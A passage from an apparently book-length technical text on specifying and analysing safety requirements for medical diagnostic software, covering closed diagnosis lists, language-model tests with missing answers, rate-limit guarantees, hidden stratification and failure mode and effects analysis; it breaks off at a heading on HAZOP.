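Philippe Smets took a different approach to the arithmetic. In *The Transferable Belief Model* (1994), he and Robert Kennes let belief rest on sets of possibilities as well as on single ones. Suppose the notes support asthma with a weight of 0.8. The remaining 0.2 goes to the whole list, which means that it favours no disease over another. The X-ray supports "pneumonia or heart failure" with 0.9 and leaves 0.1 on the whole list. To combine the two sources, one multiplies each weight from the notes by each weight from the X-ray and assigns the product to whatever the two sets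 have in common:

- asthma: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- pneumonia or heart failure: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- the whole list: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02
- nothing on the list: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The last product, 0.72, cannot be assigned to any disease, because asthma is neither pneumonia nor heart failure. Ordinary methods would delete it and scale up the rest to total one. Smets allowed it to stay on the empty set, where it can mean that the true diagnosis is not on the list.

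Conflict between the two sources can also mean that somebody attached the wrong patient's notes to the X-ray. And if an unlisted disease looks exactly like pneumonia in both sources, there is no conflict and the model assigns nothing to the empty set. The model also converts back to ordinary probabilities when somebody has to act, and the probabilities of the listed diseases then sum to one again. The hospital would therefore need a rule for acting on the 0.72 before that conversion.

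### De Dombal's computer in Leeds

Closed lists in medicine are much older than neural networks. In 1971, the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues at the General Infirmary in Leeds tested a computer program that diagnosed sudden abdominal pain. *Computer-aided Diagnosis* (Horrocks, McCann and colleagues, 1972) describes the equipment, an English Electric KDF9 computer linked to a terminal in a busy clinical department. A doctor recorded the patient's history and signs on a form, and the program used Bayes's theorem to print a probability for each disease on its list.

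*The Bayesian approach to computer-aided diagnosis* gives a simple method for estimating the likelihood of a symptom given a diagnosis, which is to take the proportion of past patients with that diagnosis who had the symptom. The likelihood of a combination of symptoms is then calculated by multiplying their separate likelihoods, which is correct only if the symptoms are independent. They almost never are, but some systems worked quite well anyway.

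The Leeds list had seven entries: appendicitis, inflamed gall bladder, blocked small bowel, pancreatitis, perforated ulcer, diverticular disease and "non-specific abdominal pain". The last was a limited catch-all for patients in whom doctors found no apparent cause, most of whom got better without surgery. It was the largest group, with 149 of the 304 patients in the trial. Its likelihoods could be estimated because many earlier patients had belonged to it.

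The computer's most probable diagnosis matched the final one in 279 patients, or 91.8 per cent. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242, or 79.6 per cent. Eight patients had conditions outside the seven categories, including a bleeding ovarian cyst and a perforated bowel cancer. These needed urgent surgery, and the program could not have named them. De Dombal's group counted all eight as failures, along with two patients whose details the doctors could not agree on. Without those ten, accuracy would have been 94.9 per cent, but the group considered that figure unrealistic because no hospital can be sure that its next patients will have a listed disease.

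Accuracy was lower elsewhere. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) studied 16,737 patients at eight centres, using a version of the program based on 6,000 patients from 13 countries. The program was right in 68.2 per cent of 5,739 cases with a known outcome. Doctors had not entered cases they thought obvious, and including those raised the figure to just over 70 per cent. *How accurate is computer-aided diagnosis?* (1989) found that the program was right in 48 to 59 per cent of 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals, compared with 65 per cent for the doctors. An amended program was right in 56 to 62 per cent.

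Diseases missing from the list are unlikely to explain most of that fall, since fewer than 3 per cent of patients in Leeds had one. Adams and colleagues attributed the difference from the first trial partly to the system's users, who were experienced registrars in Leeds but more junior doctors in the later trial. In the terms of D, S ⊨ R, the program could still satisfy its specification S after an assumption in D about how doctors record findings became false.

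The eight centres nevertheless saw large benefits. The first doctor's diagnosis was right in 45.6 per cent of cases before the system arrived and 65.3 per cent afterwards. The proportion of inflamed appendixes that burst before removal fell from 23.7 to 11.5 per cent. In the centres that compared different parts of the package, the forms alone raised accuracy from 45.7 to 56.7 per cent, and forms with computers raised it to 64.8. Sutton's (1989) review of the field, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, credited much of the effect to the structured collection of information and some to telling doctors how they had performed. A form that makes a junior doctor ask about every relevant symptom is useful even when the patient's disease is not on the computer's list.

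### A disease absent from every list

At the end of December 2019, health authorities in Wuhan reported a cluster of pneumonia cases of unknown cause. No chest X-ray software then in use could have had a label for COVID-19, because no developer had an image labelled with that diagnosis.

Without a COVID-19 label, the software's output could still be correct if another label was broad enough. COVID-19 often causes pneumonia, so "pneumonia" would have correctly described the lungs in such an image. Software that had to choose between bacterial pneumonia and heart failure would have been wrong either way. Even if the software correctly reported "pneumonia", staff would not have known from the label to isolate the patient, and they might have prescribed antibiotics, which do not work against a virus. An X-ray taken early in the illness can also look normal. "No abnormality" would then describe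 the image accurately, but the patient could still infect people in the waiting room.

A broad category is safer than a precise one because it is more likely to cover a new disease, but it is also less useful. If the hospital replaced its list with the single entry "something wrong with the heart or lungs", that entry would cover most new diseases of those organs but give a doctor almost no help.

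The developers could add the disease to the list once hospitals had a laboratory test for the virus, because the test identified patients whose X-rays could be used for training. Somebody therefore had to recognise the disease by other means first. Doctors were able to recognise it partly because they could write "unknown cause", an option that the emergency department system does not have.

### Removing the right answer from an examination

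Large language models, which learn from huge collections of text, can write that answer. Several studies have tested whether they reject a bad list.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice medical questions, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions. All six models scored lower on the altered versions of those 68. The drops ranged from 8.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, which fell from 63 correct to 57, to 38.2 for Llama-3.3-70B, which fell from 55 to 29. o3-mini fell from 65 to 54.

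Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the models matched familiar patterns instead of reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the models had learned to avoid "None of the other answers", since such options may be wrong more often than right in the questions they have seen. The test is also limited because this option was correct every time, so a program that always chose it would have scored 100 per cent.

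Newer models did better in a similar test, reported in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026). When the correct option was removed from 100 MedQA questions, Claude Opus 4.8 picked a wrong diagnosis or treatment in 18 per cent of them, GPT-5.5 in 12, Grok 4.3 in 11 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 6. On 200 questions from another set, MedMCQA, the rates were 25 to 41 per cent. The models were told that the answer might not be listed, which should have made the task easier. But some of the recorded errors may have been defensible answers. In the earlier study, the clinician rejected 32 of the 100 altered questions.

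Madrid-García and colleagues used harder cases in October 2026. Each of the 70 cases described a patient with a rheumatic disease or an illness that resembles one, and listed 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses. The true diagnosis was missing from the list in 18 cases. When the team added "None of the above" to every list, GPT-6 Sol never chose it in those 18 cases, although the model diagnosed 43 of the other 52 correctly. GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 of the 18 and in none of the 52. A small model called Laya chose it in 9 of the 18, but also in 32 of the 52 where a listed diagnosis was correct, so its 9 correct choices are weak evidence that it could recognise when the diagnosis was missing.

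With only 18 cases, a model that chose "None of the above" in 15 per cent of such cases would still have about a 5 per cent chance of never choosing it. The instruction was also to choose the most likely diagnosis, without Afrasyab's hint that the answer might be missing. The wrong options were tempting because other AI systems had proposed them as diagnoses for the same patients.

Filtering answers by probability would have given some protection against wrong diagnoses. Before the team added the extra option, GPT-6 Sol had to choose a wrong diagnosis in all 18 cases, but it gave only one of these answers a probability of 90 per cent or more. A hospital that accepted only answers that met this threshold would have accepted 24 of the 70, of which 23 were right, and left the other 46 to doctors. The threshold worked less well for Jev, one of the models built to choose from a list, for which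 11 of 14 accepted answers were right.

Changing the wording of the extra option does not reliably help. *CLEAR* (2026) gave 17 models only wrong answers and "None of the above" to choose from, then added "I don't know". Only four responded sensibly, by admitting uncertainty and choosing the other options less. Some of the others picked wrong answers more often than before.

### Models without a fixed list

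One objection is that these tests restrict language models to a fixed list of diseases, which ordinary use does not. Outside a test, a doctor can describe a patient and ask what might be wrong, and the model can name any disease in the medical literature. It could suggest carbon monoxide poisoning for the man with the clear X-ray, even if nobody had listed it. It could also describe an illness that has no name yet.

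The evidence on how well models diagnose without a supplied list is mixed. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham, which gave 21 models information about 29 standard cases in stages during 2025. According to Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities*, the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time once they had all the relevant information. They did poorly earlier, when they had to list the possible diseases to test for. A model that leaves the true disease off its own list has the same problem as a model given a fixed list that omits it.

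MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system, outperformed generalist physicians in a test of the whole diagnostic process. In the study, which Microsoft published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, the system and the physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

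These results address much of the objection to fixed lists, because nobody told the system which few diseases to consider and it had to decide what to find out next. For a patient with a rare but known disease, it would probably give better suggestions than the hospital's ranking software or a generalist working alone. A manufacturer that still kept a short list would need a reason, such as lower cost or easier checking.

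The system can recognise a rare but known disease from descriptions that doctors have written. With a new disease, it has to notice that none of the descriptions fits well enough, and say so instead of naming the closest match. A model with an unlimited vocabulary can give that answer, but we cannot tell from the vocabulary alone how often it will.

Another of Afrasyab's tests comes closer to this question, though it removed information instead of a disease. It deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and checked whether the model acknowledged the gap or answered confidently. When models from other companies judged the replies, the rate of overconfident answers ranged from 8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 33 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Those rates may be too low, because on a sample of 50 replies the AI judges approved 66 to 84 per cent, while the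 stricter of two independent clinicians approved 52 per cent. The deletions were also crude. Of the 33 prompts behind that sample, 24 broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered.

### What solved cases can measure

All the diagnostic tests in this section need a correct answer for scoring, so they measure how well a system finds diseases that are already known. Hard cases with published solutions are hard because the disease is rare or its signs are misleading. In addition, 60 of the 70 rheumatology cases came from published reports, which may have been in the models' training data.

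The missing-answer tests are a partial substitute for novel cases. A model can pass one by identifying the right disease and finding that it is not among the options. That is impossible with an unknown disease, so passing does not show that the model would recognise one. Failure is more worrying, because the model has chosen a poor fit even though its training text contains a better diagnosis. But the format may partly cause the failure, and the same model might have given the right diagnosis if allowed to answer freely.

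Researchers could imitate the arrival of a new disease more closely by testing a model on one that appeared after its training data ended. A model trained only on text from before December 2019 could be given the notes of the first patients with COVID-19. The test would show whether it suggested an unknown infection or diagnosed influenza. However, the result would cover only one disease, chosen because doctors eventually identified it, and the next new disease may be easier or harder to mistake for a known one.

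An ordinary accuracy test would show little about how a system handles new diseases. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a new disease and the system is right about 80 per cent of the others. Its overall accuracy would be 79.9 per cent if it mishandled every new case and 80.0 per cent if it handled them all correctly. The test would probably leave those patients out anyway. The Leeds trial admitted only patients who eventually received a diagnosis, and it excluded one whose appendicitis remained in doubt even after an operation.

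## What counts as unwanted behaviour and how to write it down

Analysts have to decide which behaviour is unwanted before they write requirements against it. In the previous section's tests, a wrong diagnosis counts as a failure. But some wrong diagnoses harm nobody, and a system can put a patient in danger even when it names the right disease.

### Three notions and four cases

A system can break its written specification, behave in a way that nobody intended, or contribute to harm. Software that marks every fifth patient as routine because of a programming error does all three, but these don't always occur together. If the emergency department software takes 70 seconds over a ranking instead of the specified 60, and a doctor is already treating the patient, it breaks its specification without consequences. If it mistakes a fold in a man's shirt for pneumonia and marks him urgent, nobody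 intended that, but the error may save him if he has carbon monoxide poisoning.

Safety work is concerned with harm, so unwanted behaviour here means behaviour that leads or contributes to harm, whether or not it breaks the specification. Four cases show how harmful behaviour differs from behaviour that breaks the specification. In each, the ranking and the mark arrive on time and the overall error rate stays within its limit.

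Diagnostic software gives a woman with pneumonia a 99 per cent probability of having it, and she gets the right treatment. But of all the patients for whom the software gave a disease 99 per cent, only 80 per cent had that disease. A doctor who trusts the figure may stop looking and miss what the other 20 per cent have. This fault is visible only across many patients.

In another patient, the software correctly reports a collapsed lung, but it does so because the X-ray shows a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The software may miss a collapsed lung in a patient who doesn't have a drain yet.

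A third X-ray shows signs of heart failure and a small tumour. The developers built the software to rank causes of breathlessness, so it puts heart failure first and reports nothing else. Whether this omission contributes to harm depends on the hospital. It does no harm if a radiologist reads every X-ray by the next day, but if the hospital has dropped that reading because software now examines the images, the tumour may grow for months.

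Finally, the software marks the man with carbon monoxide poisoning as routine because his condition is not on the list. The software did exactly what the developers wrote, but they did not intend this result, since they wanted nobody in danger to wait.

| Case | Breaks the specification | Unintended | Contributes to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, too much confidence | No | Yes | If doctors rely on the figure for other patients |
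| Right label for a wrong reason | No | Yes | If a later patient has no drain |
| Tumour not reported | No | No | If nobody else reads the X-ray |
| Unlisted disease marked routine | No | Yes | If the mark makes the patient wait longer |

A team that checked only the specification would pass all four cases, and one that asked only whether the developers intended the behaviour would still pass the tumour case. The last column depends on a comparison with what would have happened without the software, which makes it hard to test for.

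### Forbidden outputs and sequences

The most direct way to write down a danger identified by a hazard analysis is to forbid an event. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen.

One of Lamport's examples has two programs that share a store with room for b messages. One program puts messages in and the other takes them out. The safety property is that the first never adds to a full store and the second never takes from an empty one, so the number of messages n always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. Lamport attached a condition to each point in the two programs, then showed that the conditions are true at the start and that no single step can make them false. This proof covers every order in which the steps could occur, which is far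 too many to test.

Computer scientists now usually paraphrase a safety property as "something bad never happens". A violation occurs at an identifiable moment and nothing later can undo it, so a finite record is enough to prove that a system broke the rule. By this definition, a deadline such as "the mark will appear within one minute" is a safety property, because staff can see after one minute if no mark has appeared. "The mark will eventually appear" is a liveness property, which no finite wait can disprove.

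The hospital could impose these two safety properties:

- The system never gives a routine mark to a patient whose recorded blood oxygen is below 90 per cent.
- The system never changes an urgent mark to routine unless a doctor has confirmed the change.

A few lines of ordinary code, placed after the learned function, can enforce both rules before anybody sees the output. The rules refer only to a recorded number and a recorded confirmation, so they work even for a patient whose disease did not exist when the developers trained the function. They are not sufficient, because software that never produced any output would satisfy both. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do, and a hospital needs to specify both.

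"The system never gives a routine mark to a patient with a clot in the lungs" has the same grammatical form, but no simple check can enforce it. The hospital bought the software partly because nobody can tell on arrival which patients have clots. A CT scan may show the next day that the rule was broken, which helps with counting failures but comes too late to prevent that one. Enforcing a prohibition requires recognising the forbidden event from the information available at the time.

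Engineers can write partial rules for things they cannot fully define. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, discuss software that detects pedestrians. A standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, and an object eight feet tall or more almost certainly isn't. Neither rule covers cases such as a person in a wheelchair, which only examples can settle. The first rule also depends on recognising a leg, and "leg" is as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

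They also suggest rules that avoid naming the object at all. An invariant is a change to the input that should make no difference to the output:

F(g(I)) = F(I),

where I is an image, g is the change and F is the learned function. Brightening an X-ray slightly should not turn an urgent mark into a routine one, for example. A team can check this on any X-ray without knowing the diagnosis. The check finds inconsistent answers, but a function that gives the same wrong answer both times will pass.

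### Why "abnormal scan" resists definition

A low oxygen reading and an abnormal scan differ in how precisely they can be specified, as well as in how hard they are to detect. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, defines a domain as a collection of kinds of object, with their properties and relations and a language for making statements about them. A domain is precise to the extent that questions in its language have determinate answers in the real world, and vague to the extent that they do not. The question "Is the recorded oxygen below 90 per cent?" belongs to a precise domain.

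Ladkin's example of a vague model is a neural network that sorts magnetic resonance scans into normal and anomalous ones. The network has to identify parts of the body from the pixels, which a doctor can check more or less precisely, and then pick out areas of concern, where the standard is vaguer.

Vagueness is different from ignorance. A patient either has a clot or does not, even if nobody knows which. But two radiologists with the same complete information about a slightly enlarged heart may disagree about whether to call it abnormal, and there may be no further fact that would show either of them to be wrong.

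The developers could replace the vague word with a precise rule. Doctors often treat a heart wider than half the chest as enlarged, and software can measure that. But the rule would make errors that a radiologist would avoid. It would flag some normal hearts, because the heart looks larger on an X-ray taken from the front with a portable machine, which is how very sick patients are often X-rayed. It would also miss every abnormality that does not change the heart's width.

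In Ladkin's terms, a model can be vague and still accurate. People judge its accuracy by experience and by how well its answers match expert judgement and the patients' later outcomes. A hospital could therefore require the software to agree with the majority of three radiologists on at least 95 per cent of scans. Anyone can check this without a definition of "abnormal". But the requirement only limits how often the software may disagree with the majority, and no longer forbids any particular output.

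### Limits on the rate of unwanted behaviour

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, give a general form for such limits:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The symbols have these meanings:

- D is the data used for training. In the relation D, S ⊨ R the same letter stands for the environment assumptions, which are something else.
- a is the training algorithm, and a(D) is the function that it produces from the data.
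- g measures unwanted behaviour, on a scale where zero or less is acceptable.
- δ is the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a function with unacceptable behaviour.
- Pr is a probability over the chance involved in which data the developers happened to collect.

For the emergency department, g could be the share of urgent patients whom the function marks as routine, minus 0.02. With δ = 0.05, the constraint allows the algorithm at most a 5 per cent chance of returning a function that misses more than 2 per cent of urgent patients. This chance arises because the data may be unrepresentative.

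In one version of the method, the algorithm uses part of the data to choose a promising function and the rest to test whether that function meets the limit with enough confidence. Suppose the test data contains 1,000 urgent patients. A function with a true miss rate of 2 per cent would miss 12 or fewer in about 4 per cent of such tests, and 13 or fewer in about 6 per cent. The algorithm can therefore accept a function that misses 12 but must reject one that misses 13. If the function fails the test, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

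Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on the insulin doses that people with type 1 diabetes inject before meals. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much makes it low, which can cause confusion, coma or death. The team used a detailed computer simulation of a patient's metabolism and a dosing formula with two adjustable settings. The first days of data came from settings within a doctor's initial range, and the algorithm then searched that range for better ones. It had to ensure, with at least 95 per cent probability, that the new settings would not increase the prevalence of low blood sugar.

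For comparison, the team ran a standard algorithm that merely lost points for low blood sugar. It often chose settings that made low blood sugar more common. The constrained algorithm never did so in 200 trials, although the limit allowed it in up to 5 per cent of them. It kept the doctor's settings until it had enough evidence to change them, and with five months of data it always found new ones. Its advantage was greatest with little data, because the standard algorithm also met the 5 per cent limit after about 75 days. In further runs with ten simulated adults, the constrained algorithm stayed well below the limit.

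The user of such an algorithm does not have to know which settings are dangerous. UMass' *AI Safety*, a web page about the research, explains that a medical researcher can look at past blood sugar curves and label those that went too low. This is an advance for hazards that people can recognise but cannot trace to a cause in the software.

Even with the guarantee, if the hospital retrains the software every month with δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one of the year's twelve versions breaks the limit can be as high as 60 per cent. The method also works only during training. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that the method cannot regulate a function that somebody else's algorithm has already produced, so a hospital could not use it to restrain software it had bought.

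A more serious limit is that the guarantee applies to future patients only if they resemble the patients in D. The insulin experiment could not test this, because the same simulator produced both the training data and the days on which the team judged the results. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, write g′ for the same measure of unwanted behaviour after the system goes into use, and state the problem as

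Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ does not imply Pr(g′(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose the function misses 1 per cent of urgent patients under 70 and 5 per cent of older ones. If a tenth of the urgent patients in the data are over 70, it misses 1.4 per cent overall and meets the 2 per cent limit. In a town where half of the urgent patients are over 70, it misses 3 per cent, although neither the function nor the illness has changed.

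Giguere and colleagues fix this for shifts that the user can describe in advance. The user names an attribute whose distribution may change, such as age, and gives a range for each group's future proportion. The algorithm then tests the function against the worst mix in that range. If at most a fifth of the urgent patients will be over 70, the worst rate in the example is 1.8 per cent, which is acceptable if there are enough data to establish it. The proof assumes that the mix of patients within each group stays the same. A new disease breaks that assumption, because some patients over 70 then have an illness that doesn't appear in the data.

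The choice of measure also affects how well a limit holds up when conditions change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) uses the example of a hospital model trained on 2019 data, and proves that some criteria for treating groups equally still hold when a condition becomes more common, while others do not. The same reasoning applies to the urgent mark. If the software catches 95 per cent of urgent patients and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the rest, those two rates need not change in a bad winter. But if the share of urgent patients rises from 2 to 10 per cent, the share of all patients marked urgent rises from about 7 to 14 per cent. This would exceed a limit of 10 per cent on urgent marks, even though the software had not changed.

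### Averages that hide a dangerous group

Even when future patients do resemble the data, a system can meet a limit on an average while working badly for one group, and the average won't show it. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain such unrecognised groups, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

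Researchers examined a widely used type of model for chest X-rays, trained on a public collection of 112,120 images. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that the collapsed lungs it missed were often those without a chest drain. The team then labelled the test images by whether a drain was visible and measured the model's AUC for each group. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it, so random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

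| Collapsed lungs in the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

Drains were visible in 80 per cent of the collapsed lungs, so those cases dominated the average. They were also less dangerous, because a patient with a drain is already being treated, while an untreated collapsed lung can kill. The figures do not prove that the model relied on the drain itself, because patients with drains may differ in other ways. Either way, a hospital that wants to find untreated patients should not trust the 0.87.

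A model for detecting hip fractures had a similar weakness. It detected 98.1 per cent of 643 fractures, so its overall miss rate of 1.9 per cent would fall just within a 2 per cent limit. But it missed about 10 per cent of the 38 subtle fractures, which made up 6 per cent of all the fractures and nearly a third of the misses.

Setting a limit for every group fails as a remedy for two reasons. First, small groups contain too few patients to test the limit. If a model missed none of 38 subtle fractures, its true miss rate could still be as high as 7.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 2 per cent, the model would have to find all of 149 such fractures.

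Someone also has to identify the groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. Experts can list the important groups beforehand, but the list is limited by their understanding, and a new treatment or disease can make it obsolete. An auditor can look for patterns among the errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, but may overlook a rare and dangerous group. Software can sort the images into clusters and compare their error rates. This worked for the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 84 per cent of the collapsed lungs in a low-error cluster and 17 per cent of those in a high-error one. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the clusters did not usefully separate the known groups.

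*Beyond Metadata* (2026) reports that the groups in which medical imaging systems fail do not always match the patient information developers have. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), checks by recorded attributes such as age or sex cannot detect failures that come from unrecorded features of the image. A hospital can therefore limit the failure rate for each group it knows about, but only the limit on the average rate protects patients in other groups.

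### Constraints on what happens to patients

Forbidden outputs and error rates both describe what the software does. The hospital could instead describe what must not happen to patients, by stating that no patient with a life-threatening condition may wait longer than t minutes because of the system. In the notation D, S ⊨ R, that statement is a requirement R, while statements about forbidden outputs and error rates belong to the specification S.

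This version names no disease, so it covers carbon monoxide poisoning, COVID-19 and any new disease. It also covers the other three cases when they cause a dangerous delay, although t would have to be weeks instead of minutes for the tumour. A manufacturer could not defend itself by pointing out that the patient's condition was missing from the list.

However, the statement is hard to test. The hospital may not learn that a condition was life-threatening until much later, and may never learn it if the patient goes home and dies elsewhere. The words "because of the system" make testing harder still, because nobody can observe how long the same patient would have waited without the system. The hospital could use the software on randomly chosen days and compare outcomes, but harm is rare. If harm normally affects 1 patient in 10,000 and the software doubles that rate, the comparison needs about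 235,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A department that sees 10,000 breathless patients a year would need about 47 years to fill both groups.

Control engineers face a related problem when they define safety by states. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, give the example of a car's emergency braking. If S now stands for the set of states known to be safe and EB for the braking function, engineers have to show that

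EB(S) ⊆ S,

which means that braking from any state in the set leaves the car in the set. This also avoids listing the ways in which a crash might begin. But the argument assumes that somebody can identify the safe states, and Rueß and Burton count uncertainty about their boundary among the problems of open environments.

A hospital could try to define safe states by what staff can measure. For instance, it might require that no waiting patient goes more than 20 minutes without a new reading of pulse and blood oxygen. A supervisor can check this from the records, and the readings would reveal many patients who are getting worse, whatever their disease. They would not reliably reveal the decline of the man with carbon monoxide poisoning, because the usual finger sensor cannot distinguish blood carrying carbon monoxide from blood carrying oxygen. His reading can look normal while he is dying.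 The definition therefore again depends on an assumption about which illnesses patients have.

A sensible set of requirements would therefore combine the three forms. The statement about patients records what the hospital cares about, and investigators can use it to judge individual deaths. Developers can test the system against rate limits before release, and simple prohibitions give firm protection in the few situations a sensor can recognise.

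### Missed disease and overdiagnosis

Most of the examples so far concern missed disease. A rule that forbids only missed disease can easily do damage, because software can satisfy it by marking every patient as urgent.

Let p be the probability that a patient cannot wait, M the harm of wrongly marking such a patient as routine, and F the harm of marking a patient urgent unnecessarily. A routine mark has an expected harm of pM, and an urgent mark has an expected harm of (1 − p)F. The urgent mark is better when

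p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm, the software should mark a patient urgent whenever p exceeds 2 per cent. An absolute ban on misses treats M as infinite, which lowers the threshold to zero, so the software marks every patient urgent. The formula also shows why overconfidence is dangerous even when the ranking is right. If the software is too sure that the cause is harmless, it sets p too low, and the patient falls below the threshold.

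In an invented example with 10,000 patients, 200 of whom cannot wait, a threshold of 10 per cent misses 10 of them and wrongly marks 490 others as urgent. Lowering the threshold to 2 per cent misses only 4 but wrongly marks 684, which is about 32 more false alarms for each extra urgent patient found. If nothing in the image or notes distinguishes the last four from everybody else, they can be included only by marking all 9,800 non-urgent patients as urgent too.

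Overdiagnosis means finding a real condition that would never have troubled the patient, which makes it a different harm from a false alarm. A scan may reveal a clot so small that the body would have dissolved it, and the doctor may prescribe a blood thinner that causes a dangerous bleed. In an accuracy test, this counts as a success because the clot was there. Overdiagnosis also complicates the case of the unreported tumour. If the hospital requires the software to report everything unusual on an X-ray, the software will find some tumours early, but it will also find many harmless spots that lead to more scans and biopsies, and a needle biopsy of the lung can cause the lung to collapse.

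The insulin experiment measured the same conflict. The settings that reduced low blood sugar increased the time the simulated patient spent with high blood sugar. When Thomas and colleagues instead forbade any increase in that time, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial. They checked all 27 of its options and confirmed that each either broke the new constraint or made the overall treatment worse.

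When the initial range of settings was wider and poorer, however, the algorithm reduced both low and high blood sugar. The two harms trade off only once a system uses its information well. A hospital with poor software can reduce both missed tumours and unnecessary scans by fixing it, and a new blood test can reduce both even when the software is good. After that, someone has to decide how many unnecessary scans are acceptable for each tumour found, and they cannot decide this from more patient data alone.

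### Training for judgement instead of writing lists

One could argue for giving up on such statements altogether. A hospital relies on a new doctor's years of training rather than a list of forbidden outputs, and expects a doctor who is looking for heart failure to mention a tumour that nobody asked about. Lists also become outdated, and good judgement extends to situations that a list's writers never imagined. On this view, developers should train systems on broad experience and good examples until they respond as a careful doctor would, and should treat written prohibitions as a poor substitute.

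Much of this is right. Salay and Czarnecki accept that rules can only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian". A system with broad medical training might well report the tumour or suggest carbon monoxide, which a short list of prohibitions would never make it do. Broad competence probably prevents more harm to unforeseen patients than any list does.

But the hospital also has to know whether the training worked, and the training examples are an incomplete specification. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a written specification applies to every input of a certain kind, including those nobody has collected. They assessed the checking methods recommended in ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, and gave more weight to the strongly recommended ones. Without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods were usable, even for a model that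 people could interpret. With a specification, 97 per cent of the testing methods were usable, even for a model that nobody could interpret.

Evidence can support the claim that a system has good judgement only if somebody has stated what would count as bad judgement. The same applies to doctors, who face examinations, audits and inquiries into unexpected deaths. The criterion does not have to be precise. Those inquiries often use a vague one, such as whether a competent colleague would have sent the patient back to the waiting room. A panel can apply that standard to software too, and assessors can count the failures it identifies against a limit on the failure rate.

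Developers can train for judgement and also test against stated failures, so the two approaches are compatible. The remaining disagreement is about timing. A panel can recognise a failure that nobody described beforehand, but only after a patient has suffered it or a tester has thought to simulate it. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour "that the user never considered".

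## How hazard analysis finds unwanted behaviour, and what it misses

Hospital staff who are asked what could go wrong with new software will mostly name dangers they already know. Hazard analysis is meant to find others as well. Analysts work through a description of the system with a fixed set of questions, some of which may lead to behaviour that nobody had considered. Three widely used methods differ in what their questions cover: the system's components, the information that passes between them, or the decisions that people and software make.

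### Failure mode and effects analysis

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to military engineering in the 1940s. In an FMEA, analysts list the system's components and the ways each one could fail. They then record each failure's possible causes and its effects on the rest of the system.

In the emergency department, the list might include the link that carries images from the X-ray machine, the connection to the patients' notes, the learned function, the hand-written oxygen rule and the nurse's screen. The link could attach an image to the wrong patient. The screen could freeze and keep showing the previous patient's mark. Many teams score each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it happens and how hard it is to notice, then multiply the scores. If the team gives the frozen screen 9, 2 and 3, the product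 is 54. A swapped image might get 9, 2 and 8, because it is harder to notice when the nurse sees only the output. Its product is 144, so the team would deal with it first.

FMEA works well for links and screens because engineers know how they break. A learned function does not break in that sense. Its FMEA entry may be little more than "marks an urgent patient as routine", with a frequency the team estimates from past patients. That entry technically includes the man with carbon monoxide poisoning, but if every past patient had one of the listed diseases, the team cannot use their records to estimate how often the software will fail patients like him.

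The team may also leave him out. Every component met its specification, so anyone who defines failure as a departure from the specification will find no failure to record. Bloomfield and Rushby also count departures from implicitly expected behaviour, which would include his case. They point out that complex systems often fail because correctly working components interact in a way nobody anticipated. Their examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. Analysts who examine one component at a time can easily overlook such interactions.

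### HAZOP

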